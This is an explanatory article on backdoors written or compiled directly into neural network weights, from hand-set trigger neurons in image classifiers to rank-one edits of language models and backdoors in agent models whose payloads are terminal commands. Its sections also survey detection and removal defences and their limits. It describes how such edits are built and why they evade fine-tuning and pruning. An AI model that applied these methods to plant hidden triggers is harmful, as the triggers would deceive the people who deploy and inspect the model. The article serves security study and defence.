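# Backdoors written or compiled directly into transformer weights, and what inspecting the weights can reveal

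## What is a backdoor written directly into a model's weights?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a pattern an attacker chose. The pattern is called the trigger, and the output it produces is called the payload. On all other inputs, the model behaves like an ordinary one. A model consists of a fixed sequence of calculations and a very long list of numbers called weights. Training normally sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. An attacker can plant a backdoor by interfering with training or by writing some of the weights directly.

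In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of American street signs that recognised a stop sign correctly unless it had a yellow Post-it note on it, in which case the classifier reported a speed limit. The note is the trigger and the wrong label is the payload. They planted the behaviour by poisoning, which means tampering with the training data or the training procedure. They added mislabelled pictures containing the trigger to the training data, then trained the classifier as usual. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%, so a customer who tests the classifier on held-out photographs without the note has no reason to reject it.

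In a language model, the trigger is usually a piece of text. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) consider triggers such as a repository name in a user's request or a host name in a tool's output. Their payloads are commands, because the models they study run as agents with terminal access. The trigger text can be harmless, unlike in prompt injection, where the input contains the malicious instruction and a filter might catch it.

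### Learned and authored mechanisms

Poisoning leaves the mechanism to the training algorithm. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formula. The attacker looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

L_clean(f_θ(x_c), y_c) + λ · L_BD(f_θ(x_b), y_b)

where the first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs x_c, the second penalises a missing payload on triggered inputs x_b, and λ sets how much the second counts. Nothing in the formula determines which weights will carry the trigger. Training settles that, and the attacker may never find out.

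In a direct weight edit, the attacker computes a change and writes it into the weights without retraining the whole model. The attacker chooses which internal units will respond to the trigger and which output those units will promote. Gu and colleagues (2017) allowed for an attacker who set the parameters "by hand", but their own experiments relied on poisoning the training data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) argued that planting a backdoor does not require poisoning, and its edited image classifiers gave the attacker's label on at least 96% of triggered images. A direct edit can also include some training. Zeng and colleagues set the weights of fewer than ten neurons by formula, then optionally refine them with a few hundred training steps. This still counts as a direct edit because every other weight stays frozen.

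The difference can help or hinder an inspector. Defences that clean the training data or supervise the training run can't catch an edit made afterwards. Poisoning can also leave accidental traces, such as extra triggers, and Hong and colleagues found that careful handcrafting avoided them. But a designed mechanism may be compact and regular. Zeng and colleagues point out that their edit is detectable because it changes a few weight vectors by a lot, whereas fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) changes weights broadly. Whether an authored backdoor is easier or harder to find than a learned one probably depends on how hard its author tried to hide it.

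Software can translate a written program into the weights of a network, so an author doesn't have to set each neuron by hand. The result is called a compiled circuit. Machine learning also uses "compile" in an unrelated sense, for converting a finished model into machine code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) inserts a backdoor at that stage. A malicious compiler adds a trigger detector beside the original network and substitutes the attacker's output when the detector fires. The backdoor is not in the weights, so inspecting them cannot reveal it. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an intermediate case, in which the attacker prepares a model that behaves normally until compilation introduces tiny numerical deviations that activate the backdoor.

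### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and each layer then adds its output to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing of its own.

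Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head adds

W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

to the residual stream. Here x_j is the vector at position j, A_ij is the share of the head's attention that position i gives to position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies. The rest of the network treats each position separately. A trigger that occurred two thousand tokens ago can therefore influence the next word only through attention.

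Between the attention layers lie the multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which consist of neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give the standard form. For a vector x, neuron n has the activation

a_n = σ(w_in · x + b)

and adds a_n · w_out to the residual stream. The input weights w_in define a direction, the bias b shifts the threshold, and σ is a function that stays near zero for strongly negative values. A neuron is thus a small conditional rule: the input weights govern when it fires and the output weights govern what it adds. Many recent models use a gated version with two sets of input weights, one of which works as a switch. There is plenty of room for such rules. The last MLP of an 8-billion-parameter model that Zeng and colleagues edited has more than 12,000 neurons.

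Normalisation rescales the residual stream before a layer uses it, and again at the end. The common version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the whole vector therefore changes almost nothing, and a neuron can dominate the output only by adding something large relative to the rest of the vector. Neurons with unusually large output weights are therefore worth inspecting, but size alone does not prove tampering. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several untampered models, where they regulate how confident the predictions are.

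Finally, the model multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A higher logit means a more probable next token. An inspector can apply the same multiplication earlier in the model. As *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) explains, any vector in the residual stream has a score for each token, and sorting the scores lists the tokens closest to it. Doing this with a neuron's output weights gives a rough list of the tokens that neuron promotes, without running the model. The list is most reliable for neurons in the last layer, because later layers can transform what an earlier neuron adds.

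Looking at single numbers is much less useful. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A particular coordinate therefore has no fixed meaning, and an inspector has to look at directions instead.

### Who could make the change, and what a defender holds

Gu and colleagues worried mainly about customers who pay somebody else to train a network. For language models, Zeng and colleagues name two other possible attackers, a third party who alters an open model (one whose weights anybody can download) and redistributes it, and an insider with write access to the weights before deployment. In both cases the attacker controls the weights but not the software around the model, its standing instructions or the machine it runs on.

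People often redistribute open models, at least those without the usual refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) finds that other people repackage each of these originals 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed formats. One producer's 192 originals have led to roughly 1,800 copies. These figures aren't evidence of tampering, and other kinds of model may be redistributed less, but they give an idea of how many people can handle a set of weights before someone runs it.

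What a defender can establish depends on what they have access to. The weakest position is query access, which means sending inputs and looking at outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes only query access even for a person who has downloaded the model. That person has the weights, but in practice usually has neither the training data nor the original weights for comparison.

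In white-box inspection, the next level up in access, the defender knows the architecture, has all the weights and can observe the internal activations on any input. Papers differ in what else they assume the defender has or knows, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the defender may also have a few verified clean samples but knows nothing about the trigger or the payload. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), the defender has no clean original but knows the trigger, which is a very large advantage.

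An inspector is in the strongest position with both the supplied weights and a clean original. Subtracting one from the other gives zero for every unchanged weight. If the supplier claims to have passed on an exact copy, any nonzero difference is suspicious. If the supplier claims to have compressed or fine-tuned the model, many weights will differ for legitimate reasons, and the inspector has to find the few whose changes suggest a backdoor.

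### Four separate questions

People who ask whether inspection "works" may have any of these in mind:

1. Is a backdoor present?
2. What is its trigger?
3. What does it do?
4. Can someone remove it without answering the other three?

Answering one question about a backdoor often doesn't answer another. Cryptographers treat the question of whether a backdoor is present as a guessing game. In the version in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), a coin flip decides whether the inspector receives a clean model or a backdoored one, and the inspector has to guess which. An inspector could guess correctly every time without knowing what triggers the backdoor.

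Finding the trigger means searching through possible inputs, or searching the weights for traces of them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model. It recovered an exact token of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models. This is a strong result for identifying triggers, but the statistic gives only one token of a phrase and doesn't reveal the payload. Some token also ranks first when the model is clean, so the method needs a further threshold to determine whether a model has a backdoor at all.

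Someone who has the complete trigger can usually answer the third question by running the model and watching what it does. This is how the defender in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* observes the payload. Knowing the payload does not make the trigger as easy to find. An inspector might see from a neuron's output weights that it promotes an odd set of tokens and still be unable to tell when it fires.

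Removing a backdoor is a separate task from detecting one. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* defines success as a model that answers triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent and keeps its ordinary behaviour. A defender can attempt this with only partial knowledge. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) assumes the defender doesn't know the backdoor itself but knows what kind of task it serves, such as getting the model to comply with forbidden requests. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) already had a category for "blind" removal, in which the defender never checks whether the model has a backdoor.

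In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare blind removal, which means removing a backdoor without first detecting it, to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (the remainder after division by n) and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. This replaces the input that an attacker may have corrupted with random ones. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85 cubed), so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always correct.

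The trick works only for tasks in which one question can be turned into several random ones with the same answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks whose correct answers lie close to certain well-behaved functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. Ordinary language has no obvious equivalent, so the proofs do not apply directly to language models. They do show that a defence can work even when detecting the backdoor is impossible.

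### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. For an image classifier, this is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. For a payload of several tokens, Zeng and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if every token is correct, so success rates from the two settings are not directly comparable.

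The attacker wants to leave clean accuracy, the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, unchanged. A language model has no single accuracy, so Zeng and colleagues also measure how much the edit shifts the predicted next-token probabilities on ordinary text. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Leakage is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the payload. Leaks can expose the attacker, and a low measured rate can understate the true one. If a thousand ordinary inputs produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, or about 3,000 leaks per million uses.

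Detectors are measured by their detection rate, the share of backdoored models they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of clean models they flag. Some papers count inputs instead of models. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* tries to spot triggered inputs as they arrive, so its false positives are clean inputs that it flags.

A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on which labels count as flags. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports on a scanner that its developers tested on 22 models, 5 of them backdoored. It labelled four of the five "BACKDOORED", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "SUSPICIOUS". If only "BACKDOORED" counts as a flag, the scanner missed one backdoor and had no false positives. If "SUSPICIOUS" counts too, it caught all five backdoors, but its false positive rate was 100%.

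When backdoors are rare, even a modest false positive rate can make most alarms false. Zeng and colleagues report a detector that, without a clean original, flags 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. Suppose one in a thousand models on a public site carries such an edit. Among 100,000 models, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited ones and about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be edited.

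## How can a few hand-set weights recognise a trigger?

A single neuron can test whether two patterns are present at the same time. Take two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 when its pattern is in the input and 0 when it isn't. In a classifier of street signs, x₁ might stand for a red octagon and x₂ for a yellow square. The neuron gives both features an input weight of 1 and has a bias of −1. Its activation function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. It therefore computes

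ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 only for (1, 1), so the neuron is an AND gate. With n features, the bias becomes −(n − 1):

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − (n − 1))

If any feature is missing, the sum is at most n − 1 and the output is 0. Twenty yes/no features have about a million combinations, and one neuron with twenty input weights and a bias can pick out exactly one of them. A few numbers are therefore enough to recognise a trigger that ordinary testing is unlikely to hit.

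A NOT gate needs a negative weight. For example, ReLU(1 − x) is 1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1. An OR gate can be ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is positive when at least one feature is present. Hong and colleagues build AND, OR and NOT gates from single neurons and combine them into a small backdoor that fires when x₂ is present and x₁ is absent. One neuron inverts x₁, and a second computes the AND of that result and x₂. AND, OR and NOT can together express any yes/no condition, so a trigger can in principle be arbitrarily complicated.

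The gate still has to change the model's answer. A classifier gives each label a score and reports the label with the highest one. Suppose a stop sign scores 9 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit". If the trigger is present and the gate's output weight adds 10 to "speed limit", that score rises to 12 and the classifier reports "speed limit". Without the trigger, the gate adds 0 and the scores don't change. For the backdoor to work on every input, the output weight must exceed the largest lead any other label can have over the attacker's label.

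### Why a trained network is harder than a blank one

In a blank network, the author decides which number represents each feature, and the neurons have no other use. In a trained network, the neurons are already in use, and feature values are rarely exactly zero or one.

One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that some feature directions must then overlap, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Reading one feature therefore also picks up overlapping features that are present. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.2, an input containing only the first feature gives a reading of 0.2 for the second.

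Noise in the feature readings makes the gate's output inaccurate. Suppose each reading can be wrong by up to 0.2. On a clean image where only the first feature is present, the readings might be 1.1 and 0.2, so the gate outputs 1.1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.3 instead of 0. On a triggered image with readings of 0.9 and 0.8, it outputs 0.7 instead of 1. With an output weight of 10, the error on the clean image adds 3 points to the score for the attacker's label, which is enough to change a close decision.

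The backdoor's author could lower the bias from −1 to −1.4. The clean image then gives 0 again, but the triggered image gives only 0.3, so the output weight has to rise from 10 to about 23 to push the score as far as before. That makes the edit easier to spot for anyone who looks for large weights.

The more features a trigger combines, the more accurately each one must be read. Suppose a trigger requires n features, each of which should read 1 when present and 0 when absent, and every reading can be wrong by up to e. The highest sum without the full trigger is then (n − 1) + ne, and the lowest sum with it is n − ne. A threshold can separate the two only if e is less than 1/(2n), which is 0.25 for two features and 0.05 for ten.

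In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use a similar error bound to define when a network represents a feature well enough to compute with. Under the weaker, more common definition, a linear boundary only has to separate the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. They prove that two features can each meet this weaker definition while no single layer of neurons makes their AND linearly separable, because the gap between a feature's present and absent values can be arbitrarily small. An attacker therefore needs features whose present and absent values are clearly separated.

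Extra neurons can correct inexact readings. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) does this with two ReLU layers. The first takes a reading x and computes y = ReLU(x − 1/4), and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Every reading up to 1/4 becomes 0 and every reading from 3/4 upwards becomes 1, so the readings in the example above would become exact zeros and ones. But this requires layers for the correction, and someone who edits a finished network without changing its architecture has only the existing ones.

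Each existing neuron may also contribute to several computations. With one neuron per AND gate, a network would need 499,500 neurons to compute the AND of every pair among 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues show that far fewer can suffice if only a few features are present at a time. In their construction, each neuron tests whether at least two members of a random group of features are present. The average over all neurons whose groups contain both x₁ and x₂ gives their AND, with a small error from the other features. Their proofs concern very large networks with yes/no features, but they argue that real networks may well work this way. If they are right, overwriting one neuron slightly disturbs many computations, and an inspector can't treat a neuron as suspicious just because it behaves like an AND gate.

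### Hand-set backdoors in image classifiers

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) allowed for an attacker who sets weights "by hand", but all three backdoors they reproduced came from training. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) altered the weights of finished models, keeping every change within a small bound. But an optimisation algorithm chose the changes by repeatedly adjusting the weights until triggered inputs gave the desired output. Hong and colleagues' study, which appeared in 2021 and at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, seems to be the first systematic attempt to write the mechanism directly. It used image classifiers that are tiny compared with current language models.

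A hand-made backdoor can use neurons that the model barely needs. Hong and colleagues switched off parts of trained networks one at a time and measured the change in accuracy. In a convolutional network, which scans an image with small pattern detectors called filters, disabling any one of about 90% of the filters reduced accuracy by less than 5%, though the network could not necessarily lose all of them at once. Some neurons respond to arbitrary patterns that have little influence on the answer, and the edit turns these neurons into a path from the trigger to the attacker's label.

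As in the noisy example, the path works only if triggered and clean images produce clearly different activations. Hong and colleagues found that these activations overlapped heavily in the original networks, so the edit had to separate them. It used 3–10% of the neurons in the fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The edit is small relative to the network but much larger than the two-input gate.

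The experiments used four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR10) and the faces of public figures (PubFigs). The four architectures were a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and two deeper ones, ResNet18 and Inception-ResNet. The triggers were small squares in a corner of the image or a watermark across it. In every reported combination, at least 96% of triggered images received the attacker's label, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3 percentage points. On house numbers, one edited network kept its original 81% accuracy with 96% attack success, while another dropped from 89% to 86% with 99% success.

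The table of results leaves out combinations in which the trigger didn't suit the task or in which neither poisoning nor handcrafting worked, and it reports only the watermark for each of the two deeper networks. On the object photographs and the faces, Hong and colleagues also adjusted the trigger to suit the network instead of choosing a pattern in advance. The study therefore doesn't show that a person can make any network respond to any pattern.

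Handcrafting a backdoor takes little data. With 50 images, it reached 100% success on the object photographs, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 training images for a comparable rate. The attacker also doesn't need the original training set, so anyone who can download a model could attempt an edit.

### What defences built for poisoning missed

Only defences that work on a finished model could counter an edit made after training. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 60% of the defences work on finished models. Hong and colleagues concentrated on these.

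#### Trigger reconstruction

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses optimisation to search for the trigger. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to more than 99% of clean images. These patches should be broadly similar in size in a clean model, but in a backdoored model the patch for the attacker's label should be much smaller, because the trigger is a shortcut to that label. The method flags a label if its patch size is far below the median, relative to the typical spread. In the original study, it flagged all six backdoored models and none of the matching clean ones.

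Hong and colleagues ran the search on their handwritten-digit models, the task on which they say it originally worked best. For some edited models, the average detection rate was 10% or less, although the trigger worked more than 98% of the time. For others, the detection rate was zero and the trigger worked 93% of the time. The search assumes that the trigger is small and that it works on nearly every image, and these models broke one assumption or the other. Neither assumption concerns how the backdoor got into the weights, so a poisoned model with the same kind of trigger should be similarly hard to detect. The result therefore reflects the choice of trigger more than the handcrafting.

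A separate test compared poisoned and handcrafted backdoors by looking for the extra triggers that poisoning can leave behind, which a defender may find more easily than the real one. Hong and colleagues used an existing method to recover candidate patches from both kinds of model and tried them as triggers. In fully connected networks, patches from poisoned models worked on 44–97% of images, while those from handcrafted models worked on 13–19%. With ten possible labels, roughly a tenth of images would receive the attacker's label anyway, so 13–19% is close to failure. The difference was much smaller in convolutional networks and nearly vanished on the object photographs (14–18% against 15–16%).

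#### Fine-tuning and pruning

Some other defences try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger, by fine-tuning the model on clean data in the hope of changing the weights that carry the backdoor. This can fail with an AND gate, because training changes a weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the output. If the gate stays well below its threshold on every clean input, small changes to its input weights have no effect, so training does not change them.

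Pruning, by contrast, targets neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues found that backdoors often use such neurons, so they removed the most dormant ones first and stopped when accuracy began to fall. This cut the success rates of three trained backdoors from 99% to 0%, from 77% to 13% and from 98% to 35%. They then trained a backdoor that evaded pruning by sharing its neurons with ordinary behaviour, and countered it by combining pruning with fine-tuning, which they called fine-pruning. A neuron that stays silent on clean data is hard for fine-tuning to change, but pruning would remove it first, provided that pruning covers its layer. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer.

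Hong and colleagues compared poisoned and handcrafted models under both defences, fine-tuning for five passes over the test data and pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%. The ranges below cover the different triggers and networks.

| Defence | Dataset | Success rate afterwards, poisoned | Success rate afterwards, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Handwritten digits | 99–100% | 100% |
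| Fine-tuning | House numbers | 91–99% | 95–100% |
| Fine-tuning | Object photographs | 82–96% | 88–95% |
| Fine-tuning | Faces | 94% | 98% |
| Fine-pruning | House numbers | 69–80% | 89–96% |
| Fine-pruning | Object photographs | 93–98% | 81–90% |

Fine-tuning and fine-pruning did not remove the handcrafted backdoors, but they also had little effect on the poisoned ones. Handcrafted backdoors usually survived fine-tuning slightly better than poisoned ones. Under fine-pruning, they did better on house numbers and worse on object photographs. The assumption that backdoors live in dormant filters failed for both kinds of model.

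Fine-tuning also often restored the clean accuracy lost in the edit, so a customer who fine-tunes such a model may end up with a better classifier that still has a working backdoor. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning must remove the backdoor if it goes on long enough, since that amounts to training a new model, but most people who download a model do so to avoid that expense.

#### Parameter statistics

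An inspector might also look for outliers among the weights. The weights in one layer of a trained network usually follow a bell curve, and a crude edit would leave a few values far out in its tails. Hong and colleagues compared the weight distributions of clean, poisoned and handcrafted versions of the network in which they had changed the largest share of weights, and found no meaningful difference. They believe that even having a clean model for comparison would not help a defender, but this applies only to comparing distributions, because a defender with the exact original could find every change by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

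Weight distributions are also a crude test, because they pool thousands of weights and ignore which neuron each belongs to. Zeng and colleagues' detector for edited language models does much better by measuring each neuron's weights separately and looking for the pattern of one particular edit.

Defenders can try to destroy unusual weights without identifying them. Random noise should wipe out a backdoor made of many tiny changes, and clipping, which limits every weight to a maximum size, should weaken one that depends on a few very large values. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the defender increased the noise or tightened the limit until clean accuracy fell by 5%. The handcrafted backdoors still worked on at least 98% of triggered images after noise and at least 86% after clipping, because the changes were too large for the noise to erase but still ordinary in size, so clipping didn't remove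 them.

Hong and colleagues also tested the models on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. The handcrafted models classified 4 to 47 percentage points more of them correctly than the poisoned models did. A careful customer who took robustness as a sign that a model was sound could therefore have been misled into preferring the handcrafted ones.

The experiments support Hong and colleagues' more modest claim that researchers had designed and tested defences against too narrow a range of attackers. This was still true years later, when Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that researchers almost never tested defences against an attacker who knew how they worked. Hong and colleagues' evidence relies heavily on the same small datasets, so it doesn't show how large modern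 networks would fare.

### Can there be a complete defence?

Hong and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that no complete defence against handcrafted backdoors can exist. Their main argument is an analogy with ordinary software. A customer sends a specification to a contractor and gets back a program in machine code. The customer can scan the program for known malicious code, much as a defender can scan a model for a known weight edit. The customer can also strip out code that never runs, which is like pruning dormant neurons. But no automatic tool will find every backdoor that a contractor might invent.

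The analogy is supported by a theorem that no detector can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program ever misbehaves. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and misbehaves exactly when the detector labels it clean. The detector would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave. Hong and colleagues note that some recurrent networks, which can run for an unlimited number of steps, can perform any computation, so the same limit applies to them.

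The theorem about programs does not apply to the edited classifiers, because each performs a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs. A handwritten-digit image has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, which gives about 10^1,888 possible images. A detector could in principle try them all, although it could never finish in practice. That limit comes from computing time, which the theorem does not address.

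Hong and colleagues' other formal argument concerns computing time. Verifying a network is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm handles every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Verification is this hard because an author can wire AND, OR and NOT gates into a network that fires exactly when its inputs satisfy a logical formula. Finding an input that makes the network fire then means finding a solution to the formula, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

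But the theorem only establishes hardness in the worst case. Many large formulas are easy to solve in practice, and anyone can read the two-input gate's trigger straight from its weights. To benefit from the theorem, an attacker would have to build a backdoor whose trigger is a hard case, and Hong and colleagues don't show that their backdoors meet this condition.

A detector that flags every model is complete, in that it catches every backdoor, but it is useless. One that misses a few backdoors and raises few false alarms could be very useful, and neither theorem rules it out. Goldwasser and colleagues' results show that removal can sometimes work where detection can't. Defenders of networks also have options that defenders of binaries lack, although the ones in this study performed badly. A neural network often still works after noise, pruning and further training, whereas random changes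 to machine code usually break the program.

The claim is most convincing about adaptation, since an attacker who knows a fixed defence can look for an edit that passes it. But Hong and colleagues also believe that for any single backdoored network, there is some defence that detects it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the attacker or the defender acts last. Once an attacker has published a set of weights, the copies that people have downloaded no longer change, while defenders can keep inventing tests for them.

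Hong and colleagues would rather have the supplier prove that the training followed an agreed procedure. Their experiments leave the original question open. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* places handcrafted backdoors among the attacks with no formal guarantee against every efficient detector, because they were tested only against particular defences. Such a guarantee would take a proof covering all efficient detectors, since other defences might succeed where the tested ones failed.

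## How can a backdoor be written into a language model without retraining it?

Hong and colleagues edited small image classifiers, in which an attacker can trace a path from a patch of pixels to a label. Tracing a path is harder in a language model, which has far more neurons and can receive a trigger word almost anywhere in its input. Instead, it can be enough to change one large matrix so that it gives a new output for one chosen input and nearly the same output as before for most others. This technique comes from research on correcting facts in language models. Its main weakness is that the change also affects similar inputs.

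### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

The activations of an MLP's neurons form a vector k, and their output weights form the columns of a matrix W. The MLP adds the product Wk to the residual stream.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the matrix W as a memory. The activations k are a key, and the output Wk is the value stored under it. When a model reads "Space Needle", the activations at the last token of the name are the key, and the value helps the model answer that the tower is in Seattle. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention heads.) Because W holds a great many key-value pairs, it stores most of them only approximately.

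Suppose an author wants the key k to return a new value v. The new matrix is W′ = W + D, where D must supply the difference between the new output and the old one:

Dk = v − Wk

Infinitely many matrices D do this. A natural choice is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Each row of D must have a particular dot product with k, namely the matching entry of v − Wk. Any part of the row at right angles to k would make the row longer without changing that dot product, so the shortest possible row is a multiple of k. Stacking the rows gives

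W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is k written as a row, and kᵀk is the squared length of k. The update is rank-one because the added matrix is the product of a column vector and a row vector. The row determines which inputs the update affects, and the column determines what it adds to the output. For the key k, W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

For any other input x, the new output is

W′x = Wx + (v − Wk)(k·x)/(k·k)

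The output therefore shifts in proportion to the overlap between x and k. Unlike the AND gate, a matrix has no threshold, so even a partial match changes the output.

For a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 3). Then v − Wk is (−1, 3), and the updated matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 1).

| Input | Output before | Output after | Share of the full change |
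|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 100% |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 2.5) | 50% |

The input (0, 1) is at right angles to the key, so the edit doesn't change its output. The input (0.5, 1) overlaps with the key by half, so it unintentionally receives half of the change. In a backdoored model, this second input corresponds to a text that doesn't contain the trigger but happens to produce similar activations.

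An author can protect (0.5, 1) by using the row vector (1, −0.5) instead. Its dot product is 1 with the key and 0 with (0.5, 1), so the key still returns (0, 3) and the output for (0.5, 1) stays the same. But the output for (0, 1), which the earlier update left unchanged, becomes (0.5, −0.5). No update can change the key's output and protect both inputs, because the key equals 2 × (0.5, 1) − 2 × (0, 1). Any matrix that gives the old outputs for those two inputs must also give the old output for the key. An MLP with thousands of neurons leaves much more room, but an update can still leave the outputs for a set of inputs exactly unchanged only if the trigger's key is not a weighted sum of their keys.

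### From corrected facts to planted triggers

To find where a model stores its facts, Meng and colleagues added noise to the name of a fact's subject, then restored the original internal vectors one at a time to see which ones raised the probability of the correct answer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring an MLP output in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention output recovered only 1.6.

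They then tested whether they could change a fact by editing one such MLP, a method they called ROME. Its formula is a refined version of the rank-one update:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ/((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises which combinations of neurons fire on ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Of all the updates that map k to the new value v, this update disturbs the stored pairs least on average. If C is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the simple one above. A separate search finds v, an output vector that makes the model predict the new fact. The search uses optimisation, as training does, but doesn't change the weights. The formula then changes them in a single step.

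On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the editing method raised the share of edited statements that the model completed as intended from 22.2% to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited statements alone did not set the method apart. The more important result for security was that a short calculation could change a chosen behaviour.

Editing a fact changes the model's answer whenever someone asks about that subject, but a backdoor's trigger has to work inside texts on any subject. Attention mixes the surrounding words into the trigger's activations, so the same trigger has a different key in every text. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore used several key–value pairs for one backdoor, each taken from a different sample text. It also included pairs from the same texts without the trigger, to preserve normal behaviour, and spread the change over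 three neighbouring layers.

Fifteen sample texts were enough to edit a backdoor into GPT-2 XL and into GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Li and colleagues tested four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, completing factual statements and replying with a positive or negative attitude. When the models received an instruction but no worked examples, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time on every task. The edit to GPT-2 XL took two minutes. Poisoning the same model with the full training set took more than two hours, achieved a similar success rate on film reviews and did more damage to performance on unrelated tasks. On an unrelated question-answering test, the clean model matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, the directly edited model 44.3% and the poisoned model 31.6%.

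Some of the evidence that the edit preserved normal behaviour is weaker than it looks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the clean GPT-2 XL judged only 57.8% of film reviews correctly, and guessing would get about half right, so an unchanged score after the edit doesn't prove much. The scores with a few worked examples are better evidence, at 86.12% for the clean model and 86.08% for the edited one.

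The backdoor also survived fine-tuning on all the clean data for the task, after which the trigger still worked at least 99.9% of the time in GPT-2 XL and at least 85% in GPT-J. One reason may be the same small overlap between keys that limits leakage. A training step on an input x adds to W the product of a column and the row xᵀ, which changes the output for the trigger's key k in proportion to the overlap between x and k. If ordinary text barely overlaps with k, ordinary training does little to remove the backdoor. This reasoning covers only the edited matrix, since changes in earlier layers can alter k.

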